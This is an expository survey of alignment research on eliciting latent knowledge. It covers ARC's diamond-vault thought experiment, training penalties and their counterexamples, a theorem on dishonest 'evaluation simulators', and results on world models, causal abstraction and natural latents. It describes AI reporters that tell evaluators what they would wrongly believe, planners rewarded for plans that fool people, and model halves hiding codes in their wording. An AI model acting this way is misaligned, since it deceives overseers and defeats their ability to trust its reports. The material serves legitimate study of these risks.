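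English questions get their meaning from the human model. Answer(q, p) is the answer to question q if p describes what happened, including any uncertainty about it. When the predictor arrives at a history s′, the two reporters answer as follows:

- **Direct translator:** Answer(q, c(s′)), where c takes each of the AI's histories to the corresponding human one.
- **Human simulator:** Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = O′(s′))), which is what a person would conclude from the footage that s′ produces.

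The function c is an ontology mapping, like φ in de Blanc's corridor. In ARC's illustration, people describe the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's pack or out of the country, while the predictor has a separate variable for what is at each point in space. The direct translator searches the points until it finds the diamond, then checks which description fits. The human simulator uses the AI's model only to produce a picture, which it interprets as a person would.

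Suppose that, before looking at the screen, a person assigns illustrative probabilities of 0.98 to the diamond being safe, 0.0199 to a theft that the camera records, and 0.0001 to a theft hidden by a faked picture. If the screen then shows a diamond, the person can rule out the recorded theft, and the probability that the diamond is safe rises to 0.98/0.9801, or about 0.9999. So if s′ is a history in which a thief splices a recording into the camera cable, the human simulator answers that the diamond is there. The direct translator answers that it is gone, because c(s′) is a theft hidden by a faked picture. The human model contains this description, but a person who sees only the footage has no reason to choose it.

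The table gives five cases for the question "Is the diamond there?"

| What happens | Picture | Truth | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody comes | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No | No |
| A thief tapes a crooked photograph over the lens and takes it | Obvious photograph | No | No | No | No |
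| A thief splices in a perfect recording and takes it | Diamond | No | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |
| A fault makes the camera show an empty pedestal | Empty pedestal | Yes | No (wrong) | Yes | No |

A careful training set would contain only cases like the first three, which both reporters get right. They disagree only when the camera misleads. If the spliced recording is included with its wrong label, the human simulator scores four out of four and the direct translator scores three, so labelling errors favour the simulator. If training produces the simulator, the planner is again rewarded for plans that fool people.

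ARC tests ideas for avoiding this on paper, as a game. A builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and a breaker tries to describe a possible world in which that training would produce a bad reporter. The breaker has to find an unambiguously false answer to a plain question, in a case where the model has the information needed to interpret the question and answer it correctly. In most of these worlds, both the people and the predictor make inferences using Bayes nets, networks of variables with arrows showing what depends on what. ARC doesn't expect real systems to be so neat, but argues that a good training method shouldn't fail just because a predictor works this way.

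ARC wants a method that works however training shapes the model's internals, so even an unlikely counterexample is enough to reject a proposal. As with AIXI, this approach doesn't estimate how often a proposal would fail in practice.

### Teaching the evaluators more

The training labels contain only what people can tell from the footage, so one family of proposals aims to give the labelers more knowledge.

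A trusted person could operate the vault, try to fool an observer, and then label the scene herself. Suppose people could think of a hundred weaknesses in the camera. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and uses 9, while the observer checks 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that copied the observer would be marked wrong. But the breaker can propose a reporter that simulates an observer who checks all hundred. This reporter gets every training case right but still misses an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

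The builder can then use AI assistants to teach people the missing physics. ARC assumes, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are honest and work well. In its counterexample, training can find patterns that predict well without finding an explanation that people can follow, and the explanation may take much more computing power to find than the pattern. ARC compares a future system that predicts how proteins fold with one that can also explain why a particular protein folds as it does. It wants a method that takes only slightly more resources than training the AI without a reporter, because otherwise developers would be tempted to leave the reporter out. Within that limit, people might not learn everything the vault's AI knows. A reporter that simulated the best-taught people possible within the limit would then pass in training and fail on whatever they hadn't learned.

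This counterexample depends on the limit on cost. A commenter on *Prizes for ELK proposals* (ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge) asked whether ARC would consider the problem solved without that limit, and noted that there might be other counterexamples that were harder to state.

The most ambitious proposal in this family, which ARC calls imitative generalisation, is to search directly for the change to the human world model that would let people make the best predictions. People would then adopt the new model and use it to label scenes. This could close the gap between what people can discover and what training can discover, but it runs into ontology mismatch. We would like the search to add transistors to the model and leave "diamond" and "robber" unchanged. However, the model that predicts best may contain neither concept, in which case people who adopted it could predict footage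 but not say where the diamond was.

ARC doesn't think this is hopeless. If aliens simulating our universe gave us their program and a way to watch ourselves in it, we might find the part that corresponds to a diamond much faster than we could have discovered the program's laws. The true correspondence might be obviously right once we found it. But nobody has explained how people would recognise the correspondence in any model they might be given, which would be necessary to train a reporter.

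ARC considers the clean cases, in which the AI represents the world as atoms and people see it as solid objects, useful mainly as examples. It worries far more about messy mismatches, in which the AI's internal categories are neither finer nor coarser than ours and might not look like categories to us at all. In 2021 it noted that people could recognise only some of the computation inside large language models. It was very unsure how much of the remaining difficulty lay in ontology identification, and estimated anywhere from 5% to 50%.

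### Making the simulator more expensive

If two reporters give the same answers in training, no score based on those answers can distinguish them. ARC concluded that training would have to use information beyond the reporter's behaviour, such as its size, its speed or the parts of the predictor it reads. The builder proposes adding a penalty that applies to the human simulator but not to the direct translator.

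#### Complexity

A penalty on complexity looks promising because the simulator needs a whole human world model and a procedure for reasoning with it, while the translator needs only c. But the size of the simulator depends on the human model, and stays the same however large the predictor becomes. The size of the translator depends on how far apart the two models are. Suppose the simulator takes 50 million bits to describe. If the predictor works with solid objects, c might take 10 million bits, and the penalty selects the translator. If the predictor works with quantum fields, c has to build atoms out of fields, molecules out of atoms and people out of molecules. It might then take 200 million bits, and the same penalty selects the simulator. (All three figures are illustrative.)

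Ontology mismatch therefore makes the direct translator hard to learn. A true translation is still possible, but a false one can be easier to learn. It may not be, because a good c combined with the AI's world model already implies much of what the human world model contains, so learning c might save some effort elsewhere. Making the reporter very large to leave room for c is also risky, because a sufficiently flexible translator can match the labels without using anything the predictor represents.

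#### Computing time

The next proposal is to penalise computing time. The predictor has already computed what happened, so the translator can look up the result, while the simulator has to infer it from the footage using the human model. But if the predictor has 10¹³ variables, looking up the result is also slow, and reasoning in the human model may be fairly easy on the training scenes. Harder inferences, such as recovering a message from its encrypted form, may not give the translator an advantage either, because both reporters may fail at them. ARC found this counterexample less conclusive than the earlier ones, and left open whether a clever choice of training scenes could give the translator a lasting advantage in speed.

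#### Reliance on late stages

A related penalty applies to reporters that rely on late stages of the prediction. The simulator needs all of the predicted footage, which comes at the end. Suppose a robber puts up a screen showing a picture of the diamond, steals the diamond, and the screen rips some time later. The translator can answer "no" as soon as the predictor has computed the theft. The simulator can't answer until the predictor has also computed whether the rip will show in the footage.

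The breaker replies with a more careful robber, who tampers with the camera perfectly before deciding whether to steal anything. The predictor has then not yet computed whether the diamond will be stolen, but it has computed that people will believe the diamond is there. A reporter can therefore save time with the rule "answer yes once the predictor has computed either that the diamond is there or that people will think so". If this shortcut ever helps in training, the penalty favors it, and the reporter then fails to report the theft.

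#### Specificity and consistency

Two further proposals rely on how the reporter behaves when something else changes. A translator is specific to one predictor. For example, it might check whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, which would produce gibberish with any other predictor. The simulator needs only the footage, so it works with many predictors, and training could penalise that. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by memorising what the intended predictor looks like and outputting nonsense when given a different one. This is easy if the predictor is simple to describe, and even an enormous model of atoms can be simple to describe if every atom obeys the same few laws.

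The other proposal compares answers across scenes. If two scenes are nearly identical and the reporter's answers include tampering only in the one where a person could see it, the reporter is probably simulating a person. But training would then favour any reporter that passes the consistency checks, including one whose answers are consistent but false. ARC suspected that such a reporter always exists, but was much less sure that it would need less computation than a truthful one.

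#### What the game had shown by 2022

All of these penalties failed in the game, though ARC thought that several handled the simplest version of the human simulator. ARC also no longer thought it clear whether the problem had a hard core. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered $5,000 to $50,000 for any training strategy that handled all the known counterexamples. Its *ELK prize results* reported more and better entries than the judges had expected, with some tricks and counterexamples that were new to them. Most entries explored approaches that ARC had already considered. Because so many people arrived at the same ideas, it seems that outsiders had not overlooked an easy answer, though the contest was short.

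### Forcing predictions through human concepts

One family of contest entries made the reporter useful to a second AI. In one prize-winning version, engineers split the predictor in two. The front half processes the first part of the footage and answers questions about it in ordinary language. The back half receives no footage and has to predict the rest by querying the front half, so everything it uses has to be expressed in human concepts.

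This puts the human simulator at a disadvantage. The back half can predict that the robber's screen will later rip if the front half answers that a painted screen is standing in front of an empty pedestal, but it has no basis for that prediction if the front half answers as a viewer would, that the diamond is on its pedestal. The reporter therefore scores better by answering truthfully, provided that the training set contains enough scenes in which good prediction takes more understanding than a viewer has.

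The two halves could get round the restriction. The back half might ask what was in each frame and reconstruct the footage from the answers. Or the front half might hide a code in its choice of words, or in answers that nobody can check. Engineers could penalise long or unpredictable answers and reward those that sound human. This would make hidden codes harder to use, but the front half could still hide a code wherever it had a choice about how to answer.

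If the restriction works, it makes the AI's predictions less accurate. Suppose people have the concept "ill" but have never heard of bacteria, so illness seems random to them. An AI that modelled bacteria could predict who would start coughing next, but the restricted AI could not, because knowledge about bacteria can't be expressed in answers to the questions. The loss of accuracy is small where a short description in human terms is enough to predict what happens next, as it often might be in the vault, but large in fields where people use an AI because it has concepts unfamiliar to them.

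The other proposals leave the predictor unchanged and change only how engineers train the reporter. If the reporter accounts for a tenth of the total cost, doubling its cost is tolerable. A weaker predictor is harder to accept because a competitor can build the unrestricted one.

### A theorem about perfect feedback

The game's counterexamples are informal and leave open whether a better way of giving feedback could rule out the human simulator. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that a version of the difficulty arises even when people and the AI share all their concepts and the feedback contains no mistakes.

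They use causal influence diagrams, which are Bayes nets with added nodes for an agent's decisions and its score. An arrow into a decision shows information that the agent has when it decides. In their running example, an AI answers questions about the weather from reports of temperature, rainfall and wind. Sunshine affects all three, so the diagram has an arrow from sunshine to each, and the AI can try to infer sunshine from the reports. But no instrument records sunshine, so the developers can't check answers about it directly, and the diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the score.

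The diagram also covers changes in the world, such as a wind gauge that jams and always reads zero. An agent is robustly capable if it does as well as possible under every such change. If the score depends on the actual wind, a robustly capable agent that learned about the jam would stop trusting the gauge.

Friedl and colleagues keep two diagrams, M\* for how the world works and Mᴬ for how the agent represents it. For a question about a variable Y:

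- An answer y is truthful if Y really has the value y.
- An answer y is honest if no other value of Y is more probable according to Mᴬ, given what the agent observes.

A football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When he repeats one of their mistakes, his decision is honest but wrong. Another referee overrules a correct call because he wrongly thinks his linesmen have taken bribes. His decision is also honest but wrong, though better judgement would help him and not the first referee.

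#### When honest answers are true

Theorem 4.1 covers agents whose observations determine the value of Y. In almost all suitable environments, there is a capability level above which such an agent's honest answers are exactly the truthful ones.

The proof builds on an earlier result by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, two of the paper's authors. They showed that if an agent falls short of the best possible score by less than δ under every change in the environment, the probabilities in its model must be wrong by at most kδ, for some constant k. If the observations determine Y, the true diagram gives the right value a probability of 1, so the agent's model gives it at least 1 − kδ. Once kδ is below one half, the right value is the agent's best guess. Rewarding a very capable AI for true answers would therefore seem to be a way of rewarding it for honest ones.

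#### When the evaluator makes mistakes

In practice, an evaluator decides which answers count as true. By Theorem 5.1, every robustly capable agent is dishonest if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training. Mistakes are learnable when the agent's best guess about the evaluator's verdict sometimes differs from its best guess about the truth. Such an agent gives the evaluator's answer, and the paper calls it an evaluation simulator, a more general form of the human simulator.

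Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or flawed. For one piece with a subtle bug, say the agent assigns a probability of 0.9 to a flaw but only 0.2 to the engineer noticing it. The answer that scores best against the engineer's labels is then "correct". Random slips don't cause this problem, because if the engineer presses the wrong key 5% of the time, the most likely label is still the true one.

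#### When the evaluator makes none

Theorem 5.2 concerns an evaluator who is always right during training but would be wrong in at least one situation outside it. If the training strategy is indifferent between agents that are robustly capable in training, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest agent. The proof compares two ways of scoring:

1. One rule gives a point for the true label, and another gives a point for the label the engineer would choose.
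2. In training, the engineer is always right, so the same behaviour is best under both rules.
3. There is a possible agent that does as well as possible by the engineer's rule in every situation, including those outside training.
4. By step 2, this agent also gets full marks in training. A strategy that may produce any agent with full marks may therefore produce this one.
5. Outside training, the agent meets a bug that the engineer would miss, and labels the code correct.

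These are the two columns of the vault table again, with a proof that perfect labels can't separate them.

#### What the theorem covers

The result depends on how Friedl and colleagues define "indifferent". A strategy is indifferent between two agents if, for all the developers know, it may produce either. With that assumption, the conclusion follows quickly, and most of the proof shows that the two agents earn the same marks. The definition doesn't specify how likely each agent is, so the theorem shows only that the developers can't be certain of getting an honest agent, even if training nearly always produces one.

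The paper's abstract makes the broader claim that no feedback-based strategy that depends only on the agent's behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent. But actual training methods favour some solutions over others, even among those that behave identically on the training data. If a method provably favoured honest agents, it would not be indifferent, and Theorem 5.2 would not apply to it. The penalties ARC considered were attempts to create such a preference.

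The theorem also does not cover translation. Friedl and colleagues assume that M\* and Mᴬ contain the same variables and that a question picks out one of them unambiguously, which they say sets ontology mismatch aside. They ask what an honest answer would be if the question were about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the AI's model. So the human simulator can arise even when people can already translate the AI's concepts perfectly. Mismatch is a further obstacle because it can make the honest reporter need more resources than the human simulator. The paper offers no solution to either problem.

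Feedback based on internal states could get round the theorem, since two agents that give the same answers may compute them differently. Developers could reward an agent whose answer about sunshine depended on its representation of the weather, and penalise one whose answer depended on a model of the evaluator. Friedl and colleagues mention interpretability methods as a possible source of such feedback, but leave them to future work.

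To give this feedback, developers would need a small ontology mapping that identifies which internal state represents sunshine and which represents the evaluator's opinion of it. If they fit this mapping to cases they can check, they face the same ambiguity again, because a probe for "the diamond is there" and a probe for "people will think the diamond is there" agree on every easy case. Knowledge of the predictor's structure might distinguish the two, for example by showing which variable depends on the other. Researchers have built language models with known hidden facts to test whether it does so in trained networks.

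### A dog in the mirror

Some researchers suspect that no automatic method could safely extend human concepts from a limited set of examples, even if it could look inside the predictor. They argue from two requirements for a trustworthy reporter that answers yes-or-no questions. The reporter must never answer "yes" when the truth is "no", although it may wrongly answer "no". It must also correctly answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set of cases that people can label themselves.

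A method that always produced such reporters could be repeated:

1. Train a reporter on the easy set.
2. Add the new cases in which it answers "yes". These answers are certain to be right.
3. Treat the enlarged set as the new easy set, train a new predictor if necessary, and find another reporter.
4. Continue until no correct "yes" is left to find.

If the process ran to the end, a small set of examples would settle the question in every possible case, however strange. But according to the argument, how far to stretch a concept in strange cases depends on what people want it for, as with the chimpanzee and the word "person". The original examples were plain facts about diamonds and vaults, with no information about what people want, so it is hard to see where the method could have got that information.

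In the discussion that followed, a defender of the argument gave the example of a surgical AI that turns a pet dog into its own mirror image. Every organ works, but the dog starves. Many of the molecules in food come in a left-handed or right-handed form, and the mirrored dog can't live on the forms found on Earth. The people who labelled the training examples might never have heard of molecular handedness, but if they ask whether the dog will be healthy after the operation, we would want the reporter not to say "yes". A mirrored diamond is as good as the original, and moving or rotating the dog does it no harm. Mirroring matters for the dog but not for the diamond because of what people value in each.

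One reply is that the reporter doesn't have to settle every case. It could answer "ambiguous" for the mirrored dog, and the planner could look for a plan that gets a clear "yes". A diamond owner loses little if the vault avoids plans that would make it debatable whether she still has a diamond. The defenders answer that the reporter has to determine when to stop extending a concept, which also requires knowledge of people's values.

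Another reply is that the process reaches every case only if engineers can always find a predictor whose internal computation supports a further step. That is a reasonable hope for plain factual cases. But if the meaning of the question depends on human values in some cases, the assumption is doubtful from the start, and it is not surprising that it leads to a strange conclusion. The process might also stop at a smaller set of cases that follow fairly directly from the examples. The argument's proponents acknowledge that they have neither shown that the process reaches every case nor found a formal impossibility result. They also limit the claim to automatic methods with a safety guarantee, so people could still study a model piece by piece and decide for themselves how to extend their concepts.

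The replies are strong enough for the vault case, where a thief has either taken the diamond or not, and the right answer doesn't depend on how broadly anyone defines "diamond". ARC restricts its problem to such questions and thinks there is a good chance that they are enough for safety. As long as people stay alive, well and free to think, they can leave the harder questions to their future selves.

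For borderline cases, ARC suggests asking why things look the way they do. If someone secretly replaces a chair with an identical one, people may disagree about what "the same chair" means, but it is plainly false that the chair looks the same because nothing happened to it. This approach might catch the mirrored dog. The reporter would only have to indicate that the dog looks normal for an unusual reason, without determining whether it is healthy. However, a planner that avoided everything unusual would also reject a new operation that cured the dog.

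ARC also accepts a gap in this approach. Suppose tiny machines in Bob's brain influence him when someone asks for a random number, and he says "seven". People have no explanation for his choice beyond chance, so a reporter that called it random would pass. If the machines instead made him say that Paris is the capital of France, the reporter should not say that he answered from memory, because that would be false. A long series of influences that each looked like chance could still steer what people come to believe or want. People could catch this only if they asked about the eventual effects and the AI had predicted them.

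## Mathematical results on when one world model can be translated into another

Friedl and colleagues assumed that people and the AI already share their concepts. Other results do not rely on that assumption. But translating an AI's world model requires the AI to have one, which isn't obvious for some systems.

### Reading a world model off an agent's choices

Many trained systems have no separate component that makes predictions, and the case for the mapping would not apply to a system that acted purely from habit. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows that this exception covers fewer systems than it seems to. If a system is good enough at a wide enough range of long goals, anyone who watches its choices can work out how its world behaves.

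The agent's world has a finite number of states, and the agent can see which one it is in. When it takes action a in state s, the next state is s′ with a fixed probability P(s′ | s, a). The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. A goal is either a sequence of steps, such as reaching the kitchen and then switching on the kettle, or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of steps in its longest sequence. The agent always acts the same way in the same circumstances. For every goal of depth at most n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, so a perfect agent has δ = 0.

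Suppose a robot can throw a ball at a basket from a line, and an engineer wants to work out the chance of a throw going in from the robot's choices alone. She gives it goals that it can meet in either of two ways. It can raise its left arm and then get at most r of the next ten throws in, or raise its right arm and then get more than r in.

1. She starts with r = 0 and notes which arm the robot raises.
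2. She repeats this for each r up to 10.
3. She finds the value of r at which the robot switches from the right arm to the left.
4. She divides that value by ten.

The robot can't miss on purpose, because "throw" is a single fixed action. It can only choose the option that is more likely to succeed. If each throw goes in with probability 0.3, the chance of getting at most two in is 0.38, and at most three, 0.65. A perfect robot therefore switches at r = 3, and the engineer's estimate is 0.3. A robot with δ = 0.5 might switch anywhere from 2 to 4.

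Richens and colleagues prove that the error of such an estimate P̂ is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each throw adds two steps to the goal and raising an arm adds one, so a hundred throws make a goal of depth 201. With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.048 for a hundred throws and 0.0048 for 10,000. Even a robot with a tenth of the best possible chance of success (δ = 0.9) would give an error of at most 0.014 over 10,000 throws. We can therefore learn a lot about the world from an agent's competence at long goals, even when the agent often fails.

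Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is perfect only at goals for the very next moment, nobody can recover any information from its choices about how likely its actions are to work. Such an agent has to know which action is most likely to work, but not the probability that it will.

They also tested the extraction on agents in a randomly generated world of 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no useful guarantee for any of them. The recovered models were still accurate on average, and the average error shrank as the agents became able to handle deeper goals, at about the rate in the formula.

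### What the extracted model leaves out

Rare events are a weak point in checking plans. Suppose an action causes an accident one time in 10,000. With δ = 0.1 and a depth of 20,001, the bound on the error is also slightly over one in 10,000, so the agent may have learned nothing about the accident. More competence at longer goals would reduce the error, but at any given depth the agent could still miss sufficiently rare accidents.

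The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses predictions to choose its actions, only that its choices contain the information. The procedure recovers the world's actual probabilities, which may differ from the agent's beliefs. To recover the beliefs, we would have to assume that the agent's choices are nearly the best according to its own world model.

A more basic limitation for ontology mapping is that the engineer named the states herself. She asked about "ball in the basket" because she already had the concept, and the robot could already act on a goal that mentioned it. The procedure therefore assumes a mapping and estimates only the probabilities. If the robot's goals were expressed in its own ontology, the procedure would produce an accurate table of transitions between states that nobody could interpret.

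*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes some of the assumptions. The agent may choose at random, as long as δ is below one half. At one half, it could toss a coin to decide which arm to raise, and its choice would give no information. For agents that don't randomise, much simpler goals are enough. The engineer's goals cover all 1,024 possible orders of hits and misses, whereas Cifuentes needs only choices such as three hits in a row or ten misses in a row. The error also shrinks faster, in proportion to log n / n.

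Cifuentes's result holds even if the agent can't see which state it is in, so even a blindfolded robot would apparently have to know its world. This seemingly paradoxical conclusion follows because the goals are still about the real states. A robot that moves at random will eventually make all its throws, so it only needs to get right which arm to raise first. If the goals are about observations instead, an agent can achieve them perfectly without knowing anything about the states behind the observations.

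In ARC's vault scenario, a planner that scores plans by the predicted footage has goals about observations, so neither theorem guarantees that its world model includes the diamond's location. ARC assumes that it does. The theorems would support that assumption for an AI that was reliably good at long tasks involving the diamond itself.

### Molecules and temperature

Causal abstraction gives a precise condition for when a detailed world model and a coarse one agree. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a definition that Rubenstein and colleagues proposed in 2017.

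Call the detailed model L and the coarse model H. A function τ takes detailed states to coarse ones. An intervention is a change that someone makes to a model by hand, such as fixing a variable at a chosen value, and a function ω takes detailed interventions to coarse ones. The two models agree if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i)).

"Run" means working out what the model predicts. On the left, we make the change in the detailed model, run it and then coarsen the result. On the right, we coarsen the change first and then run the coarse model. The two results must match.

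For example, take a box with three gas molecules on each side of a wall. The detailed model records every molecule's energy. The coarse model records only the average energy on each side, which stands in for temperature. The molecules on the right have energies of 7, 8 and 9, so their average is 8. Someone may change the energies on the left before removing the wall. Collisions then share out the energy, but the total stays the same. (All the numbers are illustrative.)

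| Change on the left | Energies on the left | Run the molecules, then average | Average, then run the coarse model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 4, 6 | 36/6 = 6 | (4 + 8)/2 = 6 |
| Heat all three | 5, 6, 7 | 42/6 = 7 | (6 + 8)/2 = 7 |
| Put nearly all the heat into one | 1, 1, 16 | 42/6 = 7 | (6 + 8)/2 = 7 |

The two routes always agree, so a user who knows the average temperatures can predict what heating the left side will do without thinking about molecules. This is more useful than one true statement about the outcome, because she can also work out what would have happened under a different plan. De Blanc's method of going through the old model of the corridor was an approximate test of this kind of agreement.

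Suppose that a molecule with an energy of 15 or more sets off an explosion when the wall comes out. The last two rows have the same coarse description, but only the last one ends in an explosion. If the user adds "explosion" to the coarse model, no rule based on average energy can predict both cases correctly. She would have to add another coarse variable or exclude interventions that single out one molecule. In a real gas, collisions spread the energy out so reliably that temperature is usually enough. But an AI planner might find an arrangement where it isn't, and a mapping that worked for ordinary interventions would then fail.

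Work by Sander Beckers and Joseph Halpern inspired a stricter version, in which each coarse variable depends on its own group of detailed variables and the groups don't overlap. Trained networks seldom divide this way. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which a network is given two pairs of objects and must output "yes" if both pairs match or neither does, and "no" otherwise. A natural algorithm has one variable for whether the first pair matches, another for whether the second does, and a final step that compares them.

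To test whether the network works this way, an experimenter shows it a matching pair followed by a mismatched one, for which the right answer is "no". She then runs the network on an input whose second pair matches, and copies into the first run only the activations that supposedly represent the second pair's result. If she has found the right activations, the first run's answer should change to "yes". In an earlier experiment, Geiger and other colleagues found no separate groups of neurons that behaved like the algorithm's variables. They found the structure after rotating the space of activations, which in effect meant measuring it along different axes.

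Some programs are harder to translate. For example, a program might store the final answer and whether the first pair matches, but not whether the second pair does. Comparing the two stored values gives the missing result, so the program stores the same information as the natural algorithm, but no single variable holds the second pair's result. To set the first pair's result without changing the second's, an experimenter would have to fix one variable and change how another is computed. Whether the program counts as following the natural algorithm depends on which translations we allow, and the definition of causal abstraction does not specify these.

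### Concepts that any good model must contain

Causal abstraction applies when both models are available for comparison. People usually can't read the AI's model, so it would help to know in advance which human concepts must have a counterpart in it. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) gives a condition under which a concept must have one, using two reasoners, Alice and Bob, whom we can think of as a person and an AI.

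Alice and Bob observe the same two things, X₁ and X₂, and agree on the probability of everything they might see. Each explains the observations with latent variables, and Bob's may be nothing like Alice's. Both sets must satisfy one condition:

- **Mediation:** For anyone who knows the latent, X₁ is no further help in predicting X₂.

Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee exactly when her latent also satisfies a second condition:

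- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out the latent, and so is X₂ alone.

A latent that satisfies both conditions is called a natural latent. The proof is short. By mediation, Bob's latent contains everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. By redundancy, that includes the value of Alice's latent. In the other direction, Bob can use X₁ itself as his latent, because seeing X₁ a second time reveals nothing more about X₂. Alice can then work out her latent from his only if X₁ determines it. The same argument applies to X₂.

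#### Two batches of 500 flips

Suppose a mint makes nine types of coin, which land heads 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the time. Alice and Bob flip a coin of unknown type 500 times, then another 500 times. Alice's latent variable is the coin's type.

Mediation holds exactly, because once we know the type, the first batch doesn't help predict the second. Redundancy nearly holds, because we can identify the type correctly from either batch alone more than 97% of the time. A 50% coin averages 250 heads per batch, with a standard deviation of about 11, and a 60% coin averages 300.

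Bob may never think about types. If he models how the weight is distributed inside the coin, he can work out the type from that. If his latent is a list of the first 500 flips, he can work out the type by counting heads. Any latent that explains the connection between the batches must contain enough information to work out the type.

The guarantee fails if Alice adds an incidental detail to her latent, such as whether the first flip was heads. Mediation still holds, but the result of that flip can't be determined from the second batch, so Bob could explain everything the batches have in common without recording it. The guarantee also fails if each batch is only ten flips long. Six heads out of ten could easily come from a 50%, 60% or 70% coin, so a single batch no longer determines the type.

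The approximate version of the theorem measures errors in bits of entropy, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If Bob's latent falls short of mediation by ε₁, and each batch leaves at most ε₂ of uncertainty about Alice's latent, then Bob's latent leaves at most ε₁ + 2ε₂ of uncertainty about Alice's latent. With the nine types of coin, each batch leaves roughly 0.05 bits on average, so Bob's latent leaves at most about 0.1 of the 3.2 bits needed to specify the type.

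Wentworth and Lorell work through a similar case with two batches of 1,000 flips of a coin whose bias could be anything from 0 to 1. They ask whether heads or tails came up more often in the first batch. Knowing the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the answer, so by the theorem, knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits.

The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is another example. A sample from either end of the container is enough to determine the temperature, and once it is known, one sample provides almost no further information about the other. Temperature is therefore very nearly a natural latent, and any model that explains what the samples have in common must contain it in some form.

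#### An average error can hide a theft

An average error of a fraction of a bit can hide the cases that matter most. Suppose two cameras film the vault, with the same illustrative probabilities as before: 0.98 for a safe diamond, 0.0199 for a theft that the cameras record, and 0.0001 for a hidden theft that neither records. Each camera's picture leaves about 0.0015 bits of uncertainty about whether the diamond is there. If Bob's latent satisfies mediation exactly, it leaves at most 0.003 bits of uncertainty about the same question.

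But Bob could satisfy mediation by using the picture on the screens as his latent. That latent leaves 0.0015 bits of uncertainty, well within the guarantee, but it cannot distinguish a hidden theft from a safe diamond. A human simulator could therefore pass as a very good translation by this measure.

The theorem also requires Alice and Bob to make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. People often want an AI because it predicts some things better than they do, and the requirement fails for those predictions. It might still hold if X₁ and X₂ are more ordinary observations, since Alice and Bob can disagree about other things.

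#### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The natural abstraction hypothesis is the broader empirical claim that different minds in the same world tend to arrive at the same concepts. The theorem doesn't prove it. Wentworth and Lorell think we can already see a good deal of this convergence. For example, babies learn new words from a handful of examples, which would be hard if they didn't already have most of the concepts. Engineers have also had some success merging separately trained networks.

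The theorem suggests why this might happen. A natural latent is the smallest variable that explains the connection between the observations, so representing it would help a system with limited capacity. It is also the largest variable that can be determined from each observation alone, so using it would help a system that has to work with missing inputs. But the theorem doesn't show that training produces natural latents, or that "stolen" and "hurt" are among them. Researchers can look for evidence by measuring how similar different models' representations are.

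Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that a function from Bob's latent to Alice's exists. That function may be extremely complicated, and people still have to find it.

### A translation that fits anything

A search through very complicated translations can find concepts that the AI doesn't have. One argument for this comes from logic, where a sentence is true or false only under an interpretation, which specifies what each word refers to. Kurt Gödel proved that every consistent set of sentences in first-order logic, a standard formal language, is true under some interpretation.

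Suppose engineers train a reporter to find an interpretation of the predictor's activations that makes people's labels true. They want it to connect "diamond" to the activations that represent diamonds, but in a large network it may fit the labels equally well by connecting "diamond" to the activations that represent eggs. If some labels are wrong, the false interpretation may even fit better than the intended one. If the reporter learns the false interpretation, its answers will all be true under that interpretation but useless to anyone who reads them as ordinary English.

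The more flexible the translation, the more labels people need to rule out coincidental matches. As a rough illustration, suppose a network has a million on-off features, all unrelated to diamonds, and each is on or off at random in each scene. With diamond labels for ten scenes, about a thousand features match every label by chance (1,000,000/2¹⁰). With 30 scenes, probably none do. But if the translation can also check whether two features agree, about 470 of the roughly 500 billion possible pairs match all 30 labels.

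We might hope that testing by intervention would solve this, since a coincidental match shouldn't let anyone control the network's behaviour. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that it doesn't if the translation can be as complicated as we like. According to their theorem, any algorithm for a task maps perfectly onto any network that does the task, under these assumptions:

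- The possible inputs form a countable set, as all finite texts do.
- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, so that no information about the input is lost.
- Each layer has some setting of its activations that would produce any given output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match up with the steps of the algorithm.

The theorem covers interventions that replace a variable's value with its value from another run. Roughly, it holds because every input leaves a distinct trace in the network, so a complicated enough translation can identify the input and compute the algorithm's variables itself. When an experimenter changes one of these variables, the translation can select activations that make the network produce the right output. The network then appears to follow the algorithm, even though the translation is computing the algorithm's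 variables.

The theorem guarantees that such a map exists, but not that training can find it. Sutter and colleagues tested this with a simple language task, in which the model has to continue a text such as "Anna and Ben found a map. Ben gave it to" with the other name. The algorithm determines the order in which the names occur, then uses it to choose the answer. With a flexible non-linear map, the algorithm matched models with random weights perfectly. It also matched small models that had completed their training without learning the task.

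The results on the matching-pairs task were less extreme. The best maps for an untrained network passed just over 80% of the intervention tests. For another algorithm, which stored the first object, every kind of map passed around 50%, apparently because even the flexible maps were too small.

### Ways to limit the translation

#### Simple translations only

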